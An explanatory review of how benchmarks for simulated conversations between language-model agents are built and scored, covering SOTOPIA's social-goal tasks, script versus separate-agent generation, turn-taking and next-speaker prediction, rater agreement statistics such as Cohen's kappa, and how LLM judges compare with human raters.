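# Benchmarks for simulated human conversation among language-model agents: how they are built, how they are scored and what they measure

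## What is a simulated conversation, and what can a benchmark ask of it?

A simulated conversation is one in which a language model writes the words of at least one of the supposed humans. In a scene from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), two people bargain over an antique chair with an asking price of $100. The buyer has private instructions to get the chair for $80, and the seller has private instructions to get $90 for it. Language models can play both parts, taking turns to speak until they strike a deal or one of them walks away.

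Each of the two is an agent, a language model prompted to act as one participant, with its own instructions and memory. The buyer agent's instructions include the $80 figure but not the $90 one. An agent's instructions usually also include a persona, a description of the person it should play, such as their age, job, opinions and perhaps a secret.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or reference material with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare different models on the same test. In the chair example, the task is the scene with its two price targets, and the rule could give the buyer agent more points the closer the final price is to $80. Other benchmarks start from human data. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a collection of real Reddit discussions with a list of measurements, and applies those measurements to both real and simulated discussions. A real human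 conversation used for comparison in this way is called a reference conversation.

### Why people simulate conversations

One use of simulated conversation is testing AI assistants. A company that builds a booking assistant needs to see it deal with many customers, and hiring people to chat with it is slow and expensive. A language model can play the customer instead, acting as a user simulator. The developers then score the assistant on whether it completed the task or on how satisfied the user was. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) describes this use and a second one, producing training data. Researchers were already comparing dialogue strategies with user simulators in the 1990s, before large language models, but newer models make it easier to vary the simulated person. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue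 Systems* (2026) points out that test cases prepared in advance catch the faults the tester had in mind. An impatient or rambling simulated user may bring out a fault that nobody expected.

Other researchers are interested in the simulated people themselves. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) lists several applications: testing the design of a social platform before it has users, testing hypotheses in social science, and helping officials forecast how people may respond to a new policy. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes studies that use groups of agents to simulate how information spreads, how opinions polarise and how markets behave. Simulation appeals to researchers because they can repeat an experiment many times, in settings where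 a study with people would be expensive, slow or ethically difficult. Agents also simulate single people, such as patients in medical training.

The chair scene belongs to another category, tests of social skill. Here the agent itself is being tested, whereas the simulated customer in the booking example is only there to test the assistant. Poor simulation therefore does more harm in the booking example, where a customer more patient than real ones may let a weak assistant pass. If an agent gets the chair for $80 by bargaining in a way no human would, a researcher who only wants to know how well the model negotiates has little reason to object.

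### Four questions about one conversation

Simulated conversations serve different purposes, so a single "quality" score is of limited use. Researchers ask at least four separate questions about them, and published scores often combine the answers.

Goal completion is how far an agent achieved its aim for the conversation. It is measured separately for each agent, since a buyer can succeed while the seller fails. A price goal can be checked against the final deal, but a goal such as comforting a friend without giving advice requires judgment.

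A conversation is coherent when replies fit what came before and speakers do not contradict themselves. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a meeting participant who says that a remote control runs on one AA battery and later says that it needs two. *PICon* (2026) distinguishes internal, external and retest consistency in agents with personas. A simulated patient who denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin lacks internal consistency. A simulated student who claims to study a subject that their university does not offer lacks external consistency, because the claim conflicts with the real world. An agent that gives a different age when an interviewer repeats the question lacks retest consistency.

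Believability is how human and in character a conversation seems to a reader, and different readers may judge it differently. For example, *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of agents with emotions, instructs its scorer to check whether an agent confuses its identity with someone else's, repeats other people's words for no reason, is too polite, or speaks at greater length and more formally than people do. The scorer also checks whether the agent's personality and values stay the same throughout. Because that consistency is part of coherence, a low believability score could reflect a problem with either.

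Statistical match is how closely the measurable features of a collection of simulated conversations resemble those of a collection of real ones. One feature in ThreadBench is variation in comment length, which Yu and colleagues measure with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Comments of 5, 10 and 45 words have a coefficient of about 0.89, while comments of 18, 20 and 22 words have the same mean but a coefficient of about 0.08. Other features are how often comments reuse four-word phrases from one another and how deeply replies are nested. A single conversation cannot pass or fail on statistical match, because real conversations differ so much from one another.

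These questions can have different answers for the same conversation. In an invented version of the chair scene, the buyer's persona is a gruff retired carpenter. The buyer agent opens with "What a beautiful chair! I completely understand the $100 price, but would you consider $80?" The seller agent answers, "Thank you so much! I completely understand your budget, and I would be delighted to accept $80." The buyer agent thanks the seller warmly, and the conversation ends.

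The buyer agent has fully reached its goal, and the seller agent has missed its own by $10. The conversation is coherent because every reply fits the one before and nobody contradicts anything. Few readers would find it believable, though, since a gruff carpenter would not gush, sellers rarely cut the price by a fifth without protest, and both speakers use the same stock phrase. Judging statistical match takes more than one conversation. If 500 runs of the scene all end after three lines of similar length, while recordings of real patio sales range from a few words to half an hour of haggling, the match is poor.

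Most of these results reverse if the seller agent instead answers, "Eighty? Ninety, and I'll throw in the cushion." The buyer asks which cushion. The seller remembers that the cushion went to somebody else that morning, and the buyer grunts and leaves. Neither agent reaches its goal and the seller contradicts itself, yet many readers would find this the more human of the two conversations. People misremember and change their story, so a benchmark that rewards coherence alone may penalise a lifelike conversation.

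Statistical match can also diverge from the other three. Randomly shuffling the lines among a thousand real patio sales would leave the distribution of line lengths unchanged but turn the conversations into nonsense.

Li and Tao raise a problem that none of the four questions covers. An agent may produce a convincing transcript but reach its decisions in a way no person would, so it may respond wrongly when a researcher changes the rules or incentives. A good transcript score is only weak evidence against this.

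### Who gives the score, and in what form

Scores come from human raters, large language model (LLM) judges or computed statistics. Human raters read conversations and score or compare them. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the same. A computed statistic is the output of a formula or small program run on the text, such as the coefficient of variation above.

Human raters, LLM judges and computed statistics suit different questions. Believability depends on a reader's impression, so human raters are the natural choice for scoring it, and an LLM judge is useful to the extent that its scores follow theirs. Statistical match needs computed statistics. Goal completion may need no judge when the outcome is a number. Computed statistics give the same result every time and are much cheaper per conversation than human raters. However, they pick up only the features that somebody thought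 to measure, while human raters can notice others.

The scope of the rater's question also matters. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had human raters compare recorded calls to a booking service separately on whether the agent completed the task and on how human it sounded. If the raters had been asked only which call was "better", each would have had to choose their own weighting of the two.

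Human raters and LLM judges usually score conversations in one of two formats. On a Likert scale, they give one quality of a conversation a number, such as consistency from 1 to 10. Careful studies supply a rubric that describes what each range of numbers means, but two raters or two LLM judges may still use the numbers differently. In a pairwise comparison, they see two conversations and pick the better one or declare a tie. This removes the need for a common scale, and many people find it easier than giving a number.

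Pairwise comparison also has drawbacks. It ranks conversations without measuring how good they are, so the winner may still be poor. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five systems to 190 for twenty. Two long transcripts together may exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. Judges can also show positional bias, a tendency to pick a conversation because of its position. Züfle and colleagues check for this by presenting a pair in both orders, since a judge that responds to the content should pick the same conversation each time.

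### How to tell whether two raters agree

A reader's score is of little use if another reader would have given a different one. Researchers therefore have two or more raters score the same material and report how closely the raters agree. They compare LLM judges with human raters in the same way.

The plain percentage of agreement is misleading, because some agreement comes about by luck. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, explain this with two coins: toss them together many times and they will show the same face in about half of the tosses. Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck. Its formula is

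kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe chance agreement as the agreement that would result if each rater chose answers by tossing a biased coin, with the bias set to match how often that rater gives each answer. It equals the product of the two raters' rates for answer A plus the product of their rates for answer B.

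Suppose two raters compare pairs of conversations and must pick A or B each time. In the first case, each picks A half the time, and they agree on 60 of 100 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. In the second case, each picks A 90% of the time, and they agree on 170 of 200 pairs, or 85%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

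| | Even case | Lopsided case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of conversations | 100 | 200 |
| Both raters pick A | 30 | 165 |
| Both raters pick B | 30 | 5 |
| Raters disagree | 40 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The raters in the lopsided case agree far more often and still end with the lower kappa, a pattern that statisticians call the kappa paradox. Each rater picked B 20 times, but they picked it together only five times. Nearly all their agreement is on A, where two people who hardly read the conversations would also agree most of the time. This is likely to happen in benchmarks of simulated conversation whenever one system is much better than another and wins almost every comparison.

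A low kappa may thus come from careless raters or from one-sided material, and Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting other figures beside it. One is the agreement on each answer separately, which in the lopsided case is about 92% for A and 25% for B. Another is a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 0.50 when there are two possible answers, as if each rater flipped a fair coin. It gives 0.20 in the even case and 0.70 in the lopsided one. "Kappa" may therefore mean quite different things in two studies, and the labels some authors attach to ranges of it, such as "fair" or "substantial", have somewhat arbitrary cut-offs. Variants also exist for more than two raters and for ordered scales, on which a disagreement between 6 and 7 should count for less than one between 2 and 9.

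When raters score conversations on a scale, studies often report a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). It depends only on the order in which each rater places the conversations, so an LLM judge that scores every conversation two points higher than a person does can still reach 1. If a person ranks four conversations from first to fourth and the judge swaps the middle two, Spearman's rho, which is calculated from the squared differences between ranks, is 0.8. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that both raters place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In this example it is about 0.67.

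## How are the conversations produced, and does the method change the result?

### From scenario to transcript

Most pipelines for simulated conversation share the same steps. A researcher, or a language model working from a template, writes a scenario that gives every participant the place, the occasion and the relevant facts. Personas come next, then private information such as goals and secrets. A program picks a speaker, sends that speaker's instructions and the conversation so far to a language model, and adds the reply to the transcript. It repeats this until a stopping rule ends the conversation.

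SOTOPIA, the source of the antique chair scene, has 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Each character's profile includes public facts ("has two cats") and a secret, and how much two characters can see of each other's profiles depends on their relationship. On its turn, an agent can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The instructions let it leave if it has reached its goal or the conversation has become uncomfortable or dull.

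*SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), a system for running many such simulations at once, keeps information private with a message broker, a program that passes messages between agents and shows each one only what its role and relationships allow it to see. Customer-service tests add software tools. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), a user simulator and an assistant take turns, and a mock environment returns a result whenever the assistant calls a tool. The user simulator reveals its situation gradually, and the instructions forbid writing the full dialogue in one pass.

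The simplest stopping rule is a cap on the number of turns, but other rules can influence the outcome. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), a discussion ends when the agents have held a consensus for two consecutive rounds, when every agent passes in the same round, or when the group reaches its message cap. This rule may inflate consensus, because a group that stops soon after agreeing has little chance to disagree again. The study therefore also gives a figure for discussions that stopped for any other reason. In some conditions, *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) bars agreement until the agents have discussed for at least 30 rounds.

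### One writer or separate agents

A single model can write the whole conversation with access to both characters' goals and secrets. Alternatively, a separate agent can play each character and see only that character's information, as a person would.

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on SOTOPIA's scenarios. In script mode, one model with full information wrote the entire interaction, up to 20 turns. In agents mode, two agents took turns. In a third mode, mindreaders, the two agents also saw each other's goals and secrets. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B with five pairs of characters in each of the 90 scenarios, or 450 conversations per model and mode. GPT-4 then scored goal completion from 0 to 10.

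| Average goal completion | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents: each sees its own information | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Mindreaders: each sees everything | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Script: one model writes both parts | 8.44 | 8.40 |

The script's lead could come from knowledge or control, and the mindreaders mode separates the two by letting both agents see everything. With Mixtral, this closed 0.81 of the 0.91-point gap, so nearly all of the script's advantage came from knowledge. With GPT-3.5, it closed only 0.50 of 1.49 points. Control probably explains much of the remainder, because a single writer decides both what the buyer offers and what the seller accepts, without either having to persuade the other.

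Two of the tasks illustrate these reasons. In MutualFriends, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and must find out whether they share one. Mindreaders did about as well as the script because the only obstacle is not knowing the other person's list. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation in script mode and 39% in agents mode. One scripted character asks about Jacob almost at once, although he has no reason to pick Jacob from the five friends on his list.

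In Craigslist, a bargaining task, agents that knew the other side's target price still did not match the scripted conversations. Scripted conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for conversations between separate agents, which tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often people reach a deal in the same scenes, so we don't know which figure is more realistic.

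Scripts also usually sounded more natural to the nine graduate students who compared pairs of conversations, with 30 judgments for each comparison. Separate agents were wordy and repeated themselves.

Developers have used scripted conversations to train chatbots, so the researchers tested what a model learns from them. GPT-3.5 wrote scripts for 269 new scenarios, which yielded 1,252 usable conversations. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on these (fine-tuning) and then ran the new model in agents mode. Its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still below the scripts' 8.44. Its turns shortened to about 15 words, and the raters' preference for scripts was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

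Most of the gain in goal completion came from bargaining, where the share of conversations ending in a sale rose from 30% to 93%, apparently because the model had learned to agree rather than negotiate. The model barely improved in MutualFriends. It had learned from the scripts to name a friend early. The writer of a script knows both friend lists, so the name is always right, but an agent knows only its own list and has to guess. In one example, the fine-tuned agent asks about Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom is on the other man's list.

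These results date from 2024, and the models are now several generations old. Even then, prompting for short, casual replies worked for GPT-4 in almost all cases, though not for every other model, so the gap in naturalness may be smaller today. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-4o on SOTOPIA scenarios as a baseline for a new method, not as a replication. Script mode again scored higher on goals and fluency but worse on keeping secrets. In the new method, each agent infers its partner's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions before replying. The method beat script mode on some measures of dialogue quality, but it also drafts several replies at each turn and keeps the best-scoring one, so the inference step may not account for all of the improvement.

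*SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests how well agents handle private information in groups and compares them with people. The best model, GPT-5 with an added coaching module, scored 0.62 on a combined measure, while people playing the same roles scored 0.84. Both were nearly perfect at protecting secrets. The widest gap was in seeking information that others held, where people scored 0.78 and the model 0.32. The human sample was small, with three participants in each of five scenarios, but the weakness is plausible. A model that writes every character's lines already has all their information and doesn't need to ask for it.

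Readers often cannot tell which method a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a widely cited 2023 simulation of a small town, to find out how it produced its conversations, and found that the initial version resembled script mode. They recommend that every simulation report how much its agents can see. A label such as "agents mode" may be too coarse for this. Their paper describes that mode as giving each agent only its own character's information, but the sample prompt in the appendix hides the other character's goal and friend list while including his secret.

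### Whole conversations or one turn at a time

Script mode also differs from agents mode in that the model writes the whole conversation in one pass. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (Penzo, Guerini and colleagues, 2026) isolates this difference by having a model write group discussions either in one pass or turn by turn. The turn-by-turn version used separate prompts to create the speakers, then choose who addresses whom, then write each message. One model still saw everything, so the two methods differed in the number of steps but not in what the model knew.

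Each discussion needed four to six speakers, 15 messages of at most 50 words each, and a set number of speakers for and against a statement on a topic such as the death penalty. Everyone had to speak, and the first message had to address the whole group. The researchers used four small open models, generated 102,600 conversations for each combination of model and method, and counted how many met every constraint.

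| Conversations meeting all constraints | One pass | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 77.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.2% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.04% | 19.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 4.3% | 0.9% |

Writing conversations turn by turn worked much better than writing them in one pass for three of the four models, but it took four to eight times as much computing time. The largest differences were in counting. Llama's one-pass conversations had an allowed number of speakers 30% of the time and the right split of opinions 20% of the time, compared with 97% for both when it wrote turn by turn. This is probably because the turn-by-turn method creates the speakers and their opinions before the conversation starts.

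Readers noticed much less difference between the two methods. Penzo and colleagues asked two experienced annotators to rate 96 conversations from Llama and Qwen on scales from 1 to 5. One-pass conversations scored slightly higher for naturalness, at 4.46 against 4.29 for Llama and 4.33 against 4.00 for Qwen, but neither method scored higher on all six qualities. The annotators also agreed less about naturalness than about whether speakers kept to their opinions. They rated only conversations that had met every constraint. For Qwen, one in five one-pass conversations did so, compared with more than three in four produced by the other method, so the ratings leave out many failed conversations.

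The researchers also compared the discussions with 13,714 real conversations of the same size from a chat forum about the Ubuntu operating system. The simulated speakers addressed more of the other participants and replied to each other more often than the forum users did. The instructions explain part of this difference, because they have the first speaker address the whole group, which links that speaker to everyone. Other designs fall between the two methods by having a model write several turns per call, which also affects how realistic the conversation is.

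### Who speaks next

A program can alternate between two participants, but a larger group needs a rule for choosing the next speaker. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024), which built agents for murder mystery games, borrows one from conversation analysis, the study of how people organise talk. If the current speaker picks someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the obligation to speak next. If not, anyone else may start.

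Many simulators use a more mechanical method to decide who speaks next. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), a system in which agents plan a group trip, offers several rules as settings. Agents can speak in a fixed cycle (round-robin) or in random order. Alternatively, the current speaker can name the next one, or a facilitator can take an extra turn after each message to choose the next speaker. Two options modify these rules, one ensuring that everyone speaks once per cycle and the other letting agents pass.

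Round-robin is easy to run and gives every agent an equal share of the conversation, which real groups rarely do. It can also leave a repeating pattern in the messages. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that messages in simulated group chats were more similar in meaning than those in human group chats. A chart comparing the first 30 simulated turns with one another showed regular bands as the same agents' turns came round again.

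The number of turns a method needs also limits the choice. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) points out that when agents speak in sequence, the number of turns is the number of agents multiplied by the number of rounds. Five agents need 30 turns for six rounds, and in the same 30 turns, 20 agents would speak only once or twice each. If all agents write at the same time in each round, they can't see what the others are writing, so they can't answer a question until the next round.

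A model can also choose the speaker. In *Shaping Opinion* (2026), a small classifier scores how strongly the latest remark calls for a reply from each agent and gives the turn to the highest scorer, with a constraint that prevents one speaker from dominating. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) prompts a model to play each character in turn and asks whether that character could plausibly speak next. Several characters may answer yes, so this method does not settle who speaks next. In the simultaneous mode of *SOTOPIA-S4*, each agent reads new messages from a queue and decides whether to reply, as people do in a group chat.

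More than one person can reasonably speak next in a group conversation, so a benchmark may score the choice of speaker without a single right answer. *MPCEval* (2026) gives a higher score to a speaker who took part recently or whose earlier messages fit the current topic. This works for the usual flow of a discussion but would probably undervalue a quiet participant who speaks up with something new.

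### Can models tell whose turn it is?

Whether a model should choose speakers depends on how well it follows the turns of a conversation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the AMI corpus, recordings of meetings in which four people play members of a design team. After each utterance, models had to identify who was being addressed and predict who would speak next, without seeing what followed. The predicted next speaker also showed whether the model predicted a change of speaker.

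Twelve people did the same tasks on two of the meetings, which contain 347 utterances. They watched the video, which paused after each utterance, while text-only models read a transcript with the speakers' names. On the same utterances, people identified the addressee correctly 66.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also received audio and video, did so 61.4% of the time. On changes of turn, people scored 75.0% and Gemini 69.8%, while always guessing "change" would have scored 64.6%. The text-only model Qwen3-14B also did worse than people on both tasks.

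The result reversed for predicting the next speaker. People and models could name several candidates, and they were scored on F1, which balances the share of named candidates who were right against how often the real next speaker was among them. People scored 60.1 and Gemini 57.7, but Qwen3-14B did better than people despite having no audio or video.

The models had the advantage of a written record of the earlier conversation, while the human participants relied on memory. Removing that record cut Qwen's F1 from 51.1 to 36.9 across all ten meetings. The human participants were also non-native English speakers and took up to twice the length of the video to finish, so their scores may understate what people in a real meeting can do. The next-speaker score covered only moments when the speaker changed, so a model could score well without predicting when a speaker would stop.

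*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for voice agents, which listen to speech and answer aloud. Each of 12 systems joined three simulated people in computer-generated recordings and had to speak or stay silent when the recording ended. In the explicit condition, someone addresses the system by name and asks it to settle a disagreement. In the implicit condition, the system must infer from context that it should speak, and in the negative condition it must infer that it should stay silent.

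The last two conditions use a word game. Two teams each have a leader and a follower, and when a leader says a word, the other team's follower must answer. Suppose Rose leads the assistant's team, Mia leads the other team and Leo is Mia's follower. The assistant must answer if Mia says "penguin" but should stay silent if Rose says it, because then Leo must answer. The assistant therefore has to know whose voice it heard.

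Most systems responded at least 96% of the time when addressed by name. This test is easy because speaking is always correct, so a system that always responds would score 100%. In the game, half of the cases call for silence, so the same system would score 50%. All 12 voice agents scored between 46% and 53%. Telling five of them that several people might be speaking made no real difference. When a single person explained the rules and played directly with the assistant, GPT-Realtime reached 76% and Gemini 2.5 Live 68%, so the rules alone do not explain the failure.

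The AMI and MP-Bench results are compatible because the models received different information. Fukuda and colleagues told every model who had said each line, while the voice agents in MP-Bench had to work this out from sound. When Shih and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a written transcript of the game, it made the right decision 98% of the time with anonymous speaker labels and 49% of the time without them. The difference is partly due to how they built the benchmark, because they kept only dialogues in which a model could identify the speakers with labels and failed to do so without them. Still, the 98% shows that a text model can follow the game once it knows who is talking.

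The tasks differ too. The AMI models did best at choosing among possible speakers after a speaker change, while the game also requires a system to stay silent when it is not its turn. The game's rules set one right answer, but a real meeting often has several plausible next speakers.

Speaker labels do not guarantee accurate predictions in real conversation either. In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o correctly predicted the next speaker in three-person Japanese discussions 46.0% of the time, while guessing between the other two people would be right 50% of the time. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the model, the language, the type of conversation or the amount of context could explain the difference. GPT-4o saw about five earlier utterances, whereas Qwen's predictions in the AMI meetings kept improving with up to about 40 utterances.

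Simulated conversations are usually text with the speaker's name on every line, so the voice agents' main problem rarely arises in them. The AMI results are the better guide, and they suggest that a model chooses the next speaker more reliably than it judges whether the current speaker has finished.

### When should an agent join in?

Timing is harder still when an agent has something to say and must choose when to say it. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recruited 89 people to chat by text in groups of two to four, either planning a trip or event or discussing research. Afterwards, participants wrote messages with facts that would have helped the group, such as a price or a clarification. Each group member then marked the best turn for a message and the range of turns in which it would have been welcome, or said it should not appear at all. The 35 conversations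 produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgments.

The researchers gave these messages to 15 models, in 28 configurations, and asked when each should appear. In the live condition, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to insert the message. It could not move the message after inserting it. In a second condition, the model could see five turns ahead, and in a third it saw the whole conversation before choosing. Lay people who had not been in the chats also did the live task.

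| | Matched a participant's best turn | Fell in a participant's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models can often find a good place for a message in hindsight but miss it live. Lay people did slightly better than the average model, though the best configuration, a version of Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched a best turn 32.8% of the time. The models' usual mistake was sending a message too early. In the live condition, 46.4% of their messages came before any participant's acceptable range had opened, and only 1.0% came after every range had closed. Lay people also sent 39.7% of their messages too early.

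Some of this tendency to speak too early comes from the format. A model that must answer yes or no after every turn, and cannot take back a yes, has many chances to answer yes too early. If it had a 5% chance of a premature yes at each turn, it would have spoken too soon in about 72% of cases by the 25th turn. The models' reasoning suggests another cause. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons given for speaking, and 92.8% were that the message was relevant at that point. Only 0.14% involved weighing the option of waiting.

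Some simulators let agents volunteer or pass at every turn. A model that speaks whenever it has something relevant to say may rarely pass, and the simulated group would then lack the quiet members of a real one. The study that replays human deliberations lets agents pass so that an agent can match a person who said nothing, but this works only if the agent passes about as often as the person stayed silent.

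## What does a score for reaching social goals measure?

Researchers still use SOTOPIA's scoring scheme in 2026, both to rank models and to train them. Zhou and colleagues made 450 tasks from the 90 scenarios, with cooperative, competitive or mixed goals. In each task, two agents talk for at most 20 turns, and a judge then reads the transcript and scores each agent separately. In the 2023 experiments the judge was GPT-4, and human raters scored a sample for comparison.

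### Seven scores and one average

| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in line with its character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the conversation helped or harmed its relationship and reputation |
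| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Short-term and long-term gains |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it kept what the character wants to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and following rules as a baseline, so an agent can lose points on those two dimensions but not gain any. The overall score is the unweighted average of all seven dimensions.

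Suppose the buyer agent gets the antique chair for $84, a little above its $80 target. The judge gives it 8 for its goal, 9 for believability, 4 for knowledge, 1 for the relationship, 1 for financial benefits, and 0 for both secrets and social rules. The total is 23, so the average over the seven dimensions is about 3.29. Goal, believability and knowledge, which are scored from 0 to 10, supply 21 of the 23 points, while perfect conduct on secrets and social rules adds nothing. The best possible average is 40 / 7, or about 5.71, and the worst is −30 / 7, or about −4.29, so 3.29 is a better result than it would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Percentage gains in the overall score are also hard to interpret, because zero does not mean "nothing achieved".

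All seven dimensions have ranges ten points wide and count equally in the average, but some contribute more to the differences between models' overall scores because the judge uses much more of their range. In 2023 GPT-4 averaged 3.31 overall and the weakest model, MPT-30b-chat, averaged 1.87. Goal completion accounts for about 35% of that difference, believability for 31% and knowledge for 16%. Secrets and social rules account for almost none of it, since every model averaged between −0.14 and 0 on both.

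In a single conversation, however, one lapse can dominate the overall score. If the buyer agent fully revealed its secret and lost ten points, its overall score would fall from 3.29 to 1.86. Going from complete success to complete failure on the goal would lower the score by the same amount. This equal weighting follows from the choice of ranges, and people may weigh secrets and goals quite differently.

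### How closely GPT-4 agreed with people

To test whether GPT-4 could replace human raters, Zhou and colleagues selected 200 conversations at random. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored them under the same instructions as GPT-4. Several workers scored each agent on each dimension, and they agreed moderately with one another. The researchers averaged the workers' scores and calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and GPT-4's scores. Like a rank correlation, it runs from −1 to 1, but it measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line.

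| Correlation of GPT-4 with human raters | Models played the roles | People played the roles |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | no figure |

A squared correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can predict. That share is about half for goal completion, a fifth for believability and a twentieth for secrets. The figure for secrets is probably low in part because agents rarely leaked any, so the raters had few differences to agree on. Kappa is also lower, for the same reason, when most items belong in one category.

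When people played the roles, the correlation was lower on four of the six dimensions that have figures for both people and models. So GPT-4 judged the believability of people less reliably than that of models, which weakens any comparison of their scores.

If one rater consistently scores higher than another, that does not lower the Pearson or rank correlation between them. When GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters, it was more likely to give the higher score. It often did so on secrets and social rules, where an agent can only lose points.

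### People against GPT-4 on the hard tasks

People also played the characters, using a chat interface that did not show whether their partner was human. Zhou and colleagues used the 20 tasks that looked hardest for GPT-4, which they named SOTOPIA-hard. They collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people. The last column below averages the seven published scores.

| GPT-4's scores for | Goal completion | Believability | Average of all seven |
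|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, talking to a person | 4.85 | 9.25 | 2.59 |
| People, talking to GPT-4 | 5.95 | 9.15 | 2.68 |
| People, talking to people | 6.15 | 9.10 | 2.72 |

People reached their goals significantly more often than GPT-4, and the transcripts suggest this was because they bargained harder. With a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering $454, so any bargaining pushed the price above its target. A person opened at $400 and often settled below the target. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest a compromise, while people tended to hold out. The gap is probably wider here than it would be across all 450 tasks, because the researchers picked tasks on which GPT-4 did badly. It nearly disappears in the average of all seven scores.

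GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people on believability, however, even though the two talked differently. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people. It also habitually rephrased what its partner had just said before answering, while people usually answered directly.

A believability score above 9 mainly shows that an agent avoided gross failures. MPT-30b-chat, which often dropped its persona, stalled or failed to respond to its partner, averaged 6.17. Near the top of the scale, a more natural speaker has hardly any room to score higher, so the score cannot show which of two fluent conversations is closer to human talk. A better judge might not solve this, because human raters scoring the same conversations showed similar trends. Raters are asked only whether the behaviour seems natural and fits the character, so someone reading one transcript may have no reason to object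 to long, polite turns. Word counts would separate GPT-4 from the human speakers more clearly than the believability score does.

### Scores since 2023

The models in those experiments are long out of date. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on the same scenarios, with GPT-4o as both conversation partner and judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42 for goal completion, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 8.09.

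The newest scores, from November 2026, are in *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3.5-Flash with and without a memory of useful strategies. To build the memory, the system returns to a turning point in a finished conversation, tries three different moves and continues the conversation four times from each. It keeps the move with the best average goal score, if at least one continuation reached 7, and turns it into written advice for later conversations. Two judges scored the same final dialogues.

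| Agent | Judge | Goal completion | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 | 7.62 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.19 | 3.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on social tasks | GPT-4o | 8.78 | 3.96 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Qwen3.8-Max | 6.62 | 2.74 |
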